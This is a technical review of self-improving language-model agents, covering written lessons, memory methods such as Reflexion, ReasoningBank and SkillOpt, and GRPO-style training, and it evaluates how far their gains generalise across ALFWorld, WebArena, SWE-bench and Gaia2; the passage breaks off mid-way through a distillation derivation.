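# Self-improving language-model agents: how far learning from their own experience generalises, and where it fails

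## What does it mean for an agent to learn from its own experience?

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts over several steps in an environment, such as a program, a website, a game or a codebase. The agent reads an observation, chooses an action, and repeats this until it finishes the task or runs out of steps. Each attempt is an episode, and the full record of its observations, reasoning and actions is a trajectory. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that supplies its prompts and tools and runs its actions.

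Most agents do not change with use. Training fixes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, before deployment, and the text in its context disappears when an episode ends. A self-improving agent (many papers write "self-evolving") is one whose past episodes change its later behaviour. Either it writes down lessons and reads them before later tasks, or a training procedure uses records of those episodes to adjust the weights. Both methods can produce gains, but it is much less clear how far those gains extend beyond the tasks that produced them.

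### One household task

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulated household that an agent can explore by typing short commands. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) ran a language-model agent there and printed two of its episodes. The agent's task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp in a room that has a bed, two desks, six drawers, six shelves, a safe and a few other places to look.

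In the first episode the agent searches the drawers, then goes to desk 1, where the observation lists six objects, including a mug and a desk lamp. The agent picks up the mug but then goes looking for a lamp elsewhere. At desk 2, which has no lamp, it wrongly concludes that it has found one and twice tries to use it. Nothing happens, and the episode ends in failure.

The agent then writes a lesson. It concludes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, notes where the lamp was, and plans the next attempt: "I will go to desk 1, find the lamp, then look for the mug". On the retry it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds.

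Shinn and colleagues present this as an agent correcting an inefficient plan, but that diagnosis looks wrong. The agent took the mug first again on the successful retry, so the order didn't matter. It had
failed because it overlooked an item in a list, and it succeeded because it now had a location, desk 1, which is correct for this room and perhaps no other.

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an episode from a different ALFWorld room, where the agent has a new task, to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spends its first twenty steps on ten drawers, finds the statue on the first shelf, leaves it there, and is still looking for the lamp when its thirty steps run out. The address from the mug episode does not apply to this room. The rule about searching for the lamp first might or might not save a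 little walking. The agent did not write a lesson such as "read the whole list before leaving a surface", which would have been correct in the first room and would also have applied in the second.

### The loop in symbols

Write x for the task, θ for the model's weights and S for its memory, meaning text that the harness stores outside the weights and places in the model's context. The policy π is the rule that turns a situation into probabilities over possible actions. An episode then produces a trajectory τ:

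τ ~ π( · | x; θ, S)

The sign "~" means that the trajectory is a random draw. The same agent facing the same task twice may act differently, so a retry can succeed by luck. After the episode an updater U changes the memory, the weights or both:

(θ′, S′) = U(θ, S, τ, f)

Here f is the feedback the updater gets about how the episode went. It often comes from a verifier, a program or test that decides whether the agent completed the task, but sometimes it is only the agent's own judgement. Shinn and colleagues also tried a crude rule in ALFWorld that counted an episode as going badly if the agent took more than thirty actions or kept repeating one action with the same result.

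In Reflexion, θ stays fixed. The updater is a language model that appends a paragraph to S, and in ALFWorld the harness keeps only the last three paragraphs. The notation also covers an agent that stores raw trajectories in S, or one that rewrites the instructions in its own harness. When the agent learns through training, S may be empty and only θ changes.

An agent can learn from its own experience without its updater getting better. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reserve "recursive" for systems whose gains strengthen their capacity to produce further gains, and point out that repeated optimisation is not enough to show that this is happening. They report that existing systems retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make later ones. An agent that keeps a list of tips about desk lamps is self-improving, but not recursively.

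What the verifier checks depends on the environment, and a handful of environments recur throughout this literature:

- ALFWorld poses six types of household task across 120 rooms, and checks whether objects end up in the required place and state.
- WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy an item matching a written request and earns a score between 0 and 1 for the match.
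- WebArena consists of working websites, among them a shop, a forum and a site for software projects, on which the agent finds information or makes changes through a browser; its corrected release, WebArena-Verified, checks both the answer and the recorded network traffic.
- SWE-bench asks the agent to fix reported problems in real codebases, and runs a test suite on the result.
- τ²-Bench puts the agent in a customer-service role for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company, with a second model playing the customer.

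### How training changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler of the two main methods. It takes a set of trajectories worth copying and adjusts θ so that the model assigns higher probability to the actions in them. If h is everything the agent had seen before it took action a, training minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log π(a | h; θ)

summed over the actions in the set. The trajectories may come from people, from a stronger model, or from the agent itself, with a verifier discarding the failures. Copying someone else's trajectories has a known weakness: they pass through situations that the learner, acting on its own, would seldom reach, and offer no guidance for the situations where it does end up.

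Reinforcement learning has the model make its own attempts and adjusts θ according to the rewards. The variant that matters most here is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model, samples a group of attempts at the same task, and uses the group's average as the yardstick. With R for an attempt's reward, its advantage is

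A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose the agent tries the mug task four times and only the first attempt works, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The success lies 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. The standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives advantages of roughly +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Leaving out some safeguards that limit the size of each step, training then minimises

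L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ A log π(τ; θ)

over all N trajectories in the batch. This is the fine-tuning formula with a weight in front. Actions in the successful attempt become more likely, and actions in the failed ones less so.

Every action in a trajectory receives the same advantage. If the successful attempt opened six drawers unnecessarily, the update reinforces those actions too, and it discourages the useful step of picking up the mug in attempts that went wrong later. Over many groups, pointless actions should appear in both successes and failures, so their effects should roughly cancel, but this takes many attempts, and more when episodes are long. On software tasks used for training in *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one 9-billion-parameter model averaged 83.7 turns per attempt, with a single pass-or-fail verdict at the end.

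Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks where nearly all attempts have the same outcome, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. One success among eight attempts gets an advantage of about 2.65, while each success in an even split gets 1. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) omits the division and uses just the difference from the mean.

If all four attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. All four advantages are then zero, so the sum in the loss contributes nothing and the weights do not change. Dropping the division does not help, because each reward minus the mean is still zero. Four successes also leave the weights unchanged, but this matters less because the agent can already do the task.

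How often this happens depends on the agent's chance p of solving the task. A group of n attempts contains both outcomes with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. With groups of eight and a 20% success rate, that is 83%, which *DRIFT* (2026) uses to identify the tasks where GRPO reliably gets a learning signal. At a 1% success rate, it drops below 8%. The problem is common in practice. In one agent-training set-up that *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes, about 40% of the trajectories in a batch had zero advantage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that as a model improves during training, it also starts to produce unanimous groups on easy tasks.

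Hou and colleagues trained two small models, both weak agents, on the same 3,200 tasks and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. For fine-tuning, they had a much larger model attempt each task once and kept the successful attempts.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-tuning, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (after a short warm-up) | 11.2% | 15.9% | 21.5% | 24.4% |
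| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.2% | 58.4% | 57.9% | 59.9% |

The model that started at 53% gained about as much from its own attempts as from the larger model's. The one that started at 11% gained less than half as much, which is what one would expect if most of its groups failed outright. Other differences between the two models could contribute, so the comparison only suggests that an agent learning from experience through its weights has to succeed sometimes before it can learn to succeed more often. The fine-tuned models avoided this requirement by learning from another model's experience.

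Failed trajectories still contain useful information, though. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failures on a problem where the model could run code. Four attempts used up their length limit without calling the code interpreter, a fifth was cut off after one failed call, and the other three ran to the turn limit with a faulty algorithm. GRPO learns nothing from this group because there is no success to compare the failures with. Someone reading the eight transcripts could at least advise calling the interpreter sooner. The advantage of written lessons, and of newer training methods that use such text to update the weights, is that they can use this information even when every attempt fails.

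### Five levels of generalisation

"The agent improved" can mean different things depending on the tasks it faced afterwards. The table lists five levels, with the mug episode as the source task, meaning the task the agent learned from.

| Level | Example | What the agent can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Same task retried | The same mug, lamp and room | Everything, including where objects are |
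| New instance | A statue and a lamp in another bedroom | The type of goal, the commands, the usual places for things |
| Harder task | The same kind of goal with more places to search or fewer steps | The same, with less room for wasted moves |
| New task type | Heating a potato and putting it on a counter | The commands and how the household responds to them |
| New environment | Buying a lamp in WebShop | General habits, such as reading a list to the end |

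Success at the first level is repair, while success at any other level is transfer, which has to be tested on held-out tasks that played no part in the learning. The boundaries between levels are less neat in practice than in the table. ALFWorld has two grades of new instance. Its "seen" test set keeps the rooms from training but moves the objects, while its "unseen" set uses new rooms with different layouts. *S³Gym* (2026), a benchmark of seven text games, combines levels by letting agents explore under lenient settings and then testing them on held-out settings that are generally stricter.

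Each row of the table removes something that a lesson might have depended on. The mug lesson worked as repair because the lamp had not moved. In another bedroom, the lamp's recorded location is no use, and the lesson offers only a rule about search order, which was never the cause of the failure. Following that rule may even do harm, because an agent with thirty steps that walks to desk 1 first has fewer left for looking elsewhere. A lesson can therefore help on its source task and hurt on the next one, and retrying the source task would not reveal this.

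Repair is also hard to distinguish from luck. Shinn and colleagues' agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over twelve trials, but a comparison agent that started again without writing anything also kept solving new tasks until the sixth or seventh trial. Reflections clearly added something beyond retrying. The 134 tasks come from ALFWorld's "unseen" set, but the rooms are new only relative to the benchmark's training set. The agent returned to the same room at every retry, so the result belongs at the first level. Even the first level can be hard. On WebShop, the same method improved so little over four trials of 100 shopping requests that the experimenters stopped the run.

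The rows are ordered by how much changes, which is only loosely related to how hard the tasks are. Shridhar and colleagues trained their own agent, BUTLER, on expert demonstrations in the text version of the household. On mug-and-lamp tasks, its best success rate was 69% in familiar rooms and 39% in new ones. On tasks where it had to cool an object and put it away, it did better in the new rooms, 91% against 76%. Each test set has only 13 to 25 tasks, so a few lucky episodes could account for much of either gap. A single score in a new setting is hard to interpret without a score for the same agent, on the same tasks, without the learning.

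### From Reflexion to the "era of experience"

Reflexion appeared in March 2023 and popularised having an agent write down a lesson from an attempt and then retry the task. Two other systems from that year aimed to reuse what the agent learned on other tasks. Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, saved working programs as skills it could call again later, and ExpeL compared failed with successful attempts to derive rules meant to hold across tasks. None of the three changed the model's weights. In 2024, GRPO provided a standard way to train the weights from experience with relatively little compute.

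*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), a chapter from a forthcoming MIT Press book, published in April 2025, argues that imitation of human data is approaching its limits. In mathematics, coding and science, Silver and Sutton write, models have used up most of the high-quality data or soon will, and human text doesn't contain discoveries that people have not made yet. They argue that a supply of data that keeps pace with the learner has to come from the learner's own interaction with the world. Existing systems, they say, carry little or nothing over from one episode to the next. They want agents that learn from one long stream of experience, with rewards taken from measurable consequences such as exam results, sales or a resting heart rate. Their broad definition of reinforcement learning includes both adapting by updating weights and adapting by using feedback in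 context. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton has since cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents of this kind.

The practical reasons for wanting agents to learn after deployment are more modest than superhuman discovery. Silver and Sutton note that a fixed system can become badly adapted when the world around it changes, for instance when hardware breaks. *S³Gym* describes how AI companies currently handle this by placing "forward-deployed engineers" with customers to fit a general model to local data formats and workflows and to keep improving the system as it fails. An agent that learned from its own failures would take over part of that job, but it would also be harder to supervise. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, though they expect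 agents that can notice human concern and adjust to partly make up for this.

Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by trial and error, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is a strong example of learning from experience, but the conditions were about as favourable as they get. Every attempt could be checked exactly with a proof checker, and each took little enough compute that the system could make millions. An agent that fails to find a lamp or update a customer's order may get only one try and no feedback on whether it succeeded.

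## How do agents write lessons and reuse them?

An agent that gets only one try at a task cannot average over many attempts, but it can write down a lesson from that try. Memory methods store such lessons as text and leave the weights θ unchanged, so a person can read, correct or delete everything the agent learns.

The loop has five steps:

1. **Reflect.** A model receives the task, the trajectory and any feedback, and works out what went right or wrong.
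2. **Write.** The model puts its conclusion into a lesson, usually in a set format.
3. **Store.** The harness appends the lesson to memory or merges it with what is already there.
4. **Retrieve.** When a new task arrives, the harness picks the lessons to show. It often does this with embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings.
5. **Act.** The agent reads the lessons as extra instructions and then chooses its actions as usual. Nothing forces it to follow them.

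The methods differ at every step, and this section compares them using the mug-and-lamp episode. Only Reflexion ran on that episode, so the mug lessons given for the other methods are invented to illustrate their formats.

### Reflexion and ExpeL

Reflexion has an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that uses the score and the record of the attempt to write advice. Storage and retrieval are simple because the memory holds only a few reflections, all about the task the agent is retrying. The advice seems to help. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, Shinn and colleagues compared an agent that could see its previous attempt with one that also had a written reflection on it. The agent with the reflection scored 8 percentage points higher. But the model has to be good enough to diagnose its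 own mistakes. StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, solved 26% of a set of Python problems both with and without reflections.

ExpeL uses this loop to derive its cross-task rules. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExpeL's agent retries each training task with Reflexion until it succeeds, and a model then compares the successful and failed trajectories.

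This comparison provides evidence that a single failure doesn't. The two mug attempts rule out the search order as the explanation and show that the agent succeeded on the retry by using the lamp on the desk where it had found the mug. A rule from this pair might be "after finding the object, look for the lamp on the same surface before leaving", which is much better than the lesson Reflexion produced.

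Allard and colleagues criticise ExpeL for adding all of its rules to every later prompt, relevant or not, which scales poorly as rules accumulate. They also point out that it needs several attempts at each task, which a deployed agent often can't have because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

### Workflows and reasoning lessons

In *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), a model reads past experiences, each consisting of an instruction and a trajectory, and writes procedures called workflows, which the harness adds to the agent's memory. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), which compares several memory designs, describes these workflows as action templates abstracted from successful trajectories. The memory stays compact because it grows with the variety of procedures, not the number of episodes.

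The failed mug episode would therefore contribute nothing. The successful retry had three actions, which might become "go to the place with the object, take the object, use the lamp". This template looks more general than Reflexion's lesson because it no longer mentions desk 1. But the mug and the lamp happened to share a desk, so the template has no step for carrying the object to a lamp somewhere else, which the agent with the statue needed to do.

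*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores strategies instead of action sequences, and takes them from failures as well as successes. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of content. An item from the failed mug episode might be titled "Check the whole observation", with content explaining that the agent left a desk to look for a lamp that was on it. For a new task, the harness retrieves the items whose source tasks have the most similar embeddings. It simply adds new items to the store.

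ReasoningBank uses a language model, rather than a verifier, to judge whether each attempt succeeded. A different prompt then extracts strategies from apparent successes and pitfalls from apparent failures. On WebArena's shopping site, the judge was right 72.7% of the time. On the same site, ReasoningBank with Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.5% using only successful episodes and 49.7% when it also used failed ones. When Ouyang and colleagues added failures to Agent Workflow Memory, its score fell from 44.4% to 42.2%. This makes sense, because a failed action sequence is a bad template even when a model abstracts it well.

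ReasoningBank can also use more computation on each task. The agent makes several attempts, and a model compares them before writing lessons, much as in ExpeL. Making five attempts per task raised the success rate of a single randomly chosen attempt on the shopping site from 49.7% to 53.0%. Because only one attempt counted, the gain apparently came from better lessons rather than more chances to succeed.

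### Editing one document

A store that only grows will collect duplicates and contradictions. The alternative is to maintain one document and revise it, but having a model rewrite the whole document after each task can abruptly shorten it and make the agent less accurate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They tracked an earlier memory system on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write code to operate simulated apps. After 60 steps, the memory had 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory into 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

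Their own method prevents it by never letting a model rewrite the whole memory at once. The memory is a "playbook" of short bullets, each with an identifier and counts of how often it was useful or harmful. A Generator attempts the task and marks which bullets were useful or harmful. A Reflector extracts lessons from the attempt, and a Curator turns them into a few new or changed bullets. Ordinary code merges these into the playbook, and a separate step removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. After the mug episode, the playbook might gain "desk lamps are usually on desks" and "use a lamp only where the observation lists one". If the first bullet repeatedly led the agent to desks without lamps, its harmful count would rise.

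Zhang and colleagues argue that the playbook should be long, because language models can pick out what is relevant from a detailed context, and summaries lose the particulars about tools and common errors that agents need. They concede that some tasks need only a single rule. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also has a model revise the procedure that builds the context. It reports higher accuracy on the training tasks than Agentic Context Engineering, with 4.8 times fewer attempts.

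*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) borrows ideas from neural-network training to revise a "skill", a document of a few hundred to 2,000 tokens of instructions that the harness places in the agent's context. The agent attempts a batch of training tasks, 40 by default, and a second model, the optimizer, reads the trajectories in groups of eight. The optimizer proposes additions, deletions and replacements, ranks them, and applies only the top few. This cap on edits works like a learning rate, because it limits how much the skill can change in one step.

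The agent then attempts a separate set of validation tasks with the edited skill. If the score doesn't strictly improve, the edit is discarded and added to a list of rejected edits, which the optimizer is given in later steps so that it doesn't propose them again. At the end of each pass through the training tasks, a slower update compares the old and new skills on the same tasks and records longer-term advice.

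SkillOpt would be unlikely to keep a lesson such as "Go to desk 1". In a group of eight trajectories from different rooms, that location is right only once, while a habit such as leaving a surface without reading the full list of what is on it may appear several times. Even if the optimizer proposed the lesson, it would be accepted only if it raised the agent's score across 140 validation rooms. The final skills in SkillOpt contain only one to four accepted edits.

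The validation step is not always necessary. In *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026), a coding assistant read a single batch of results and edited the skill directly, with no validation. The resulting skills beat those produced by four full passes of SkillOpt on a mathematics benchmark and a document-reading benchmark. On spreadsheets, however, the edited skill scored lower than the original, and the procedure had no way to catch this.

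In *Evo-Harness* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the agent works through a stream of tasks, seeing each only once. After a failure, it writes a candidate memory with four parts: the lesson, the situation that should trigger it, the evidence, and a hint about how widely it applies. For the mug episode, the evidence would be the observation at desk 1, which listed a lamp that the agent overlooked. A model called the evolver then compares all the candidates from a batch with the existing guidance and decides whether to add, merge, revise or skip each one. Wei and colleagues call this compiling experience into the harness, but in their experiments the result is still natural-language guidance, from which the harness selects a few entries for each task.

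The evolver keeps general guidance, which applies across tasks, separate from guidance on particular topics. "Read the whole list" would be general, while "hold the object, then switch on the lamp" would belong to one type of household task. Which kind matters more depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem subset of SWE-bench, general guidance alone scored 66.7%, almost as much as both kinds together (67.0%), while topic guidance alone scored 64.3%. On CL-Bench, a much more mixed set of reasoning tasks, topic guidance alone scored within half a point of both kinds together, while general guidance alone scored less than one point higher than no guidance.

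### How large are the reported gains?

The table gives success rates that the developers of four methods report, with the same model in both columns.

| Method | Model | Benchmark | Without lessons | With lessons | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Flash | WebArena | 40.5% | 48.8% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 54.0% | 57.4% | Ouyang and colleagues |
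| Agentic Context Engineering | DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld | 42.4% | 59.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| SkillOpt | GPT-5.5 | ALFWorld | 83.6% | 95.5% | Yang and colleagues |
| SkillOpt | GPT-5.5 | SpreadsheetBench | 41.8% | 80.7% | Yang and colleagues |
| Evo-Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2 | 62.9% | 73.0% | Wei and colleagues |
| Evo-Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Lite | 63.7% | 67.0% | Wei and colleagues |

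All of these results measure transfer to new instances, so they are better evidence of generalisation than Reflexion's score on retried rooms. The agent either learned on separate training tasks or worked through the benchmark once, with each lesson available only to later tasks. But the websites, apps and tools stayed the same. ReasoningBank's hardest test of transfer within WebArena is a group of 29 tasks that each span several sites. The agent's successes rose from three to four with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from two to four with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from zero to one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ouyang and colleagues call the improvement notable, but four extra successes across three models are weak evidence.

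Most of the large spreadsheet gain came from having suitable instructions at all, since a skill written by a human expert already took GPT-5.5 from 41.8% to 72.9%. On a mathematics benchmark, by contrast, the human skill added less than one point to a score of 37.6%, while SkillOpt raised that score to 66.9%. Expert instructions can also do harm. In ALFWorld, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 73.1% without a skill, 56.7% with the expert's skill and 85.8% with the skill SkillOpt developed with that model. Learning from the agent's own episodes seems most valuable where people can't easily guess what the agent will get wrong.

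It is harder to tell which parts of SkillOpt are responsible. Without the cap on edits, the mathematics score fell from 61.3% to 57.3%, but Yang and colleagues elsewhere report 56.5% for what appears to be the same default setting, so chance could produce a gap of that size. The drop was much larger on spreadsheets, where removing both the slow update and the optimizer's notes to itself cut the score from 77.5% to 55.0%.

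Some methods also made agents worse. In Ouyang and colleagues' comparison, Agent Workflow Memory raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on WebArena to 44.1% but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 40.8%. Later re-tests of both Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank gave less favourable results. Wei and colleagues found that Evo-Harness lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Lite from 58.0% to 55.3% when the model wrote its own guidance. Guidance from the stronger Opus 4.7 didn't help Sonnet either, although Sonnet's guidance did help Opus. Sonnet may have had more trouble using the lessons than writing them.

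### Experiential Reflective Learning

Allard and colleagues' method, Experiential Reflective Learning, requires only one attempt per task and a pass-or-fail verdict. They tested it on Gaia2, a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. It has several "universes" with the same apps but entirely different contacts, files and calendar entries. The agent collected lessons from 244 tasks in eight universes and then attempted 76 tasks in two others, where knowledge of how the email tool works still applied but remembered addresses were useless.

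After each attempt, the agent writes what the paper calls a heuristic, which consists of an analysis of the outcome and a guideline with a trigger and an action. One example comes from a failed task that included moving a dinner and emailing the guests. The agent had passed the guests' names to a tool that accepts only email addresses. The resulting guideline's trigger is having to send an email when only names are available, and its action is to look up the addresses in the contacts app first.

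The analysis attributes the failure to this error. That may be wrong, because the agent noticed the error, found the addresses and sent the email successfully, so the task could have been marked as failed because of another part. Like the mug lesson, this one may rest on a bad diagnosis, but it is still true in the next universe because it describes a tool, whereas the mug lesson describes the location of an object.

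For each new task, a model reads the stored heuristics and ranks them by their tasks' similarity to the new one, the variety of experience they cover and how informative they are. The top 20 go into the agent's instructions. GPT-5-mini attempted the tasks and wrote the heuristics, but the stronger GPT-5.2 ranked them, so the agent did not improve entirely on its own.

The baseline is a ReAct agent, which writes a short thought before each action. Gaia2's Execution tasks require changes across several steps, and its Search tasks require finding information. The results are averages over three runs:

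| What the agent had in its context | Execution | Search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons (ReAct baseline) | 43.1% | 53.6% | 48.3% |
| Raw trajectories as examples | 41.7% | 51.2% | 46.4% |
| ExpeL's rules and examples | 45.8% | 56.0% | 50.9% |
| 20 heuristics, chosen by GPT-5.2 | 51.4% | 60.7% | 56.1% |
| 20 heuristics, chosen by embeddings | 50.7% | 56.0% | 53.3% |
| Heuristics without selective retrieval | 44.4% | 63.1% | 53.8% |
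| Heuristics from failures only | 50.0% | 67.9% | 58.9% |
| Heuristics from successes only | 52.1% | 47.6% | 49.9% |

The headline gain of 7.8% is in percentage points. The success rate rose from 48.3% to 56.1%, which is 18 more successes in 228 attempts. The heuristics mostly helped the agent do reliably what it could already do sometimes. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose by 8.3 points on Execution and 10.6 on Search, while the share it solved at least once rose less.

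Allard and colleagues' conclusion that selective retrieval is essential seems too strong. With randomly chosen heuristics, the score peaked when the agent had around 40 to 60 of them and fell when it had more, so an agent can have too many unfiltered heuristics. But the best random selection still scored 53.8%, only 2.3 points below the score with heuristics chosen by GPT-5.2. Scores in this experiment vary by that much for no obvious reason. For example, when embeddings were used to retrieve two, three, four and five heuristics, the scores were 46.7%, 50.5%, 53.0% and 49.5%.

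The case for heuristics over raw trajectories is stronger. The agent did slightly worse with whole trajectories than with no examples. Heuristics still did better than trajectories when both versions used the same number of experiences, so their advantage was not only that they are shorter and more of them fit in the context. With 40 experiences in the context, the gap on Search was 23.8 points, though by then the trajectories were approaching lengths at which the model's performance starts to suffer.

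Heuristics from failures alone did better than the full method because of their results on Search tasks, where they could rule out strategies that don't work. On Execution tasks, heuristics from successes were slightly more useful. Allard and colleagues recommend using both when the mix of future tasks is unknown. This is sensible, although 28 Search tasks are too few to put much weight on the exact ranking.

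The comparison with ExpeL is not quite equal, because ExpeL's rules came from 76 training tasks, with up to three retries each, while Experiential Reflective Learning used all 244.

Several further experiments mark out the method's limits:

- **No verdicts.** When the agent had to judge its own attempts, it was right about 70% of the time and the average fell to 51.2%, still above the baseline.
- **Learning while using earlier lessons.** In an iterative version the agent retrieved heuristics while it was still collecting them. It did better on the source tasks but reached only 50.7% on the test tasks. Allard and colleagues suggest that a guided agent makes fewer and narrower mistakes, so its lessons miss the basic errors that new tasks provoke.
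- **Customer service.** On τ²-Bench the average rose only from 36.7% to 38.0%. In the telecoms domain it fell from 30.0% to 28.3%, and the share of tasks solved in all three runs went from 10% to zero. There the customer also has tools to operate, so the same advice can work in one conversation and fail in the next.
- **Cost.** The heuristics add about 20,000 tokens to the instructions at every turn, and the total bill for the test rose by 40%.

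Allard and colleagues also show an episode in which the agent uses a lesson. In an earlier failure, it had tried to reschedule an event by creating a new one and leaving the original in place. The resulting lesson says to delete the original afterwards. When asked to replace some wine tastings, the agent repeatedly cites this lesson, each time creating the new event and then deleting the old one. The agent clearly used the lesson in its reasoning, but it may not have needed it, because the request itself said to delete the old events.

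### Storing whole trajectories

Raw trajectories worked well in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025), although they did not help the agent on Gaia2. The agent in this paper starts with a few human-written examples (18 in ALFWorld), attempts training tasks, and saves every trajectory that succeeds, without writing lessons. At each decision in a later task, it retrieves the stored segments most relevant to its current situation. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised success on held-out ALFWorld tasks from 73% to 89%. The gains were smaller on database queries (75% to 79%) and on a game about combining elements (55% to 64%).

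The ALFWorld gain is about as large as the gain from giving the agent two or three attempts at each task, or from switching to the larger GPT-4o, which scored 88% with the original examples. The full gain took 3,500 training tasks, but the first 100 were enough to reach 84%. Later trajectories matter less because the agent retrieves each one less often as the collection grows.

Sarukkai and colleagues left out failures because the agent would need to know which parts of a failed trajectory to imitate and which to avoid. Successes have a milder form of the same problem, since an agent can succeed in spite of bad decisions. They therefore scored each stored trajectory τ by what happened when the agent used it:

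Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) / Σ fᵢ(τ)

The sums run over the tasks for which the agent retrieved τ. Here fᵢ(τ) is the number of times it retrieved τ during task i, and oᵢ is 1 if that task succeeded and 0 if it failed. A trajectory retrieved five times in a successful task and three times in a failed one scores 5/8. The score measures only association, so a trajectory retrieved mainly in easy tasks will score well. Sarukkai and colleagues compare trajectories for the same source task and keep the best one, which should remove some of that bias.

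They also built five collections in parallel and periodically replaced the worst with a copy of the best, because early differences in what the agent happened to store led to large differences later. Using both kinds of selection together raised the success rate on ALFWorld to 93%.

Differences in the tasks and the retrieval may explain the conflict with the Gaia2 result. ALFWorld has only a few types of task and a small set of commands, so at least one of thousands of stored successes is likely to closely match the current step. Gaia2 has 101 tools, requests with several unrelated parts, and far fewer stored attempts. Allard and colleagues also gave their agent complete trajectories, while Sarukkai and colleagues' agent looked up a relevant segment at each decision. An example is useful only if it resembles the current situation quite closely, whereas a rule about email addresses applies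 whenever the agent has to send an email.

### Learned skills in deployed software

SkillOpt ran inside two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Its harness writes the current skill to SKILL.md, next to the task files, and the agent reads it there. With GPT-5.5 as the model in both, the learned skills raised the average score on five benchmarks by 24.8 points in Codex and 19.1 in Claude Code. A spreadsheet skill developed in Codex scored 81.8% when used in Claude Code, about the same as the 80.4% for a skill developed there.

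Products like these can therefore use learned lessons without any change to the model. The learning took place outside them, with a separate optimizer model and tasks that a program could score. A company whose agent works for real customers has plenty of trajectories but often no such scores, and it can't rerun past requests to test an edit. *TeleTune* (2026) avoids the need for a live environment by testing edits on recorded data. Its optimizer looks for prediction errors in the data, proposes small edits to a library of workflows and skills, and keeps them only if they improve a score on a separate part of the data.

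Long memories also cost less to run than their length suggests, because model providers can cache text that stays the same between requests and charge less for it. When Zhang and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input tokens came from the cache, which cut the input bill by 82.6%.

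## How do agents train on their own lessons?

A stored lesson helps only while it is in the agent's context. It takes up space there on every task, the harness has to select the right lesson, and the agent may still ignore it. Training avoids these problems by changing the agent's weights so that it behaves as if the lesson were in its context.

An agent can train on the better action it took while reading a lesson, or on the text of the lesson itself. Most methods train on the action. One method that trains on the text alone has roughly matched reinforcement learning on software tasks, even though the agent practises writing explanations rather than doing the tasks.

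### Copying the action without the lesson

Suppose the agent in the mug episode is standing at desk 1 with the mug in hand. Without a lesson in its context, it uses the lamp there with probability 10% and walks away with probability 90%. With the lesson "read the whole list before leaving a surface" in its context, it uses the lamp with probability 80%. The model with the lesson is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. They can have identical weights and differ only in their context. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher.

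Write e for the lesson, h for everything the agent has seen so far, and θ₀ for the weights before training. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ π(a | h, e; θ₀) log [ π(a | h, e; θ₀) / π(a | h; θ) ]

The sum runs over the possible actions a. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, and only the student's half of it depends on θ. What remains to minimise is the average of −log π(a | h; θ) over the actions that the teacher would choose. Sampling actions a′ from the teacher estimates that average:

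L(θ) = −Σ log π(a′ | h; θ)

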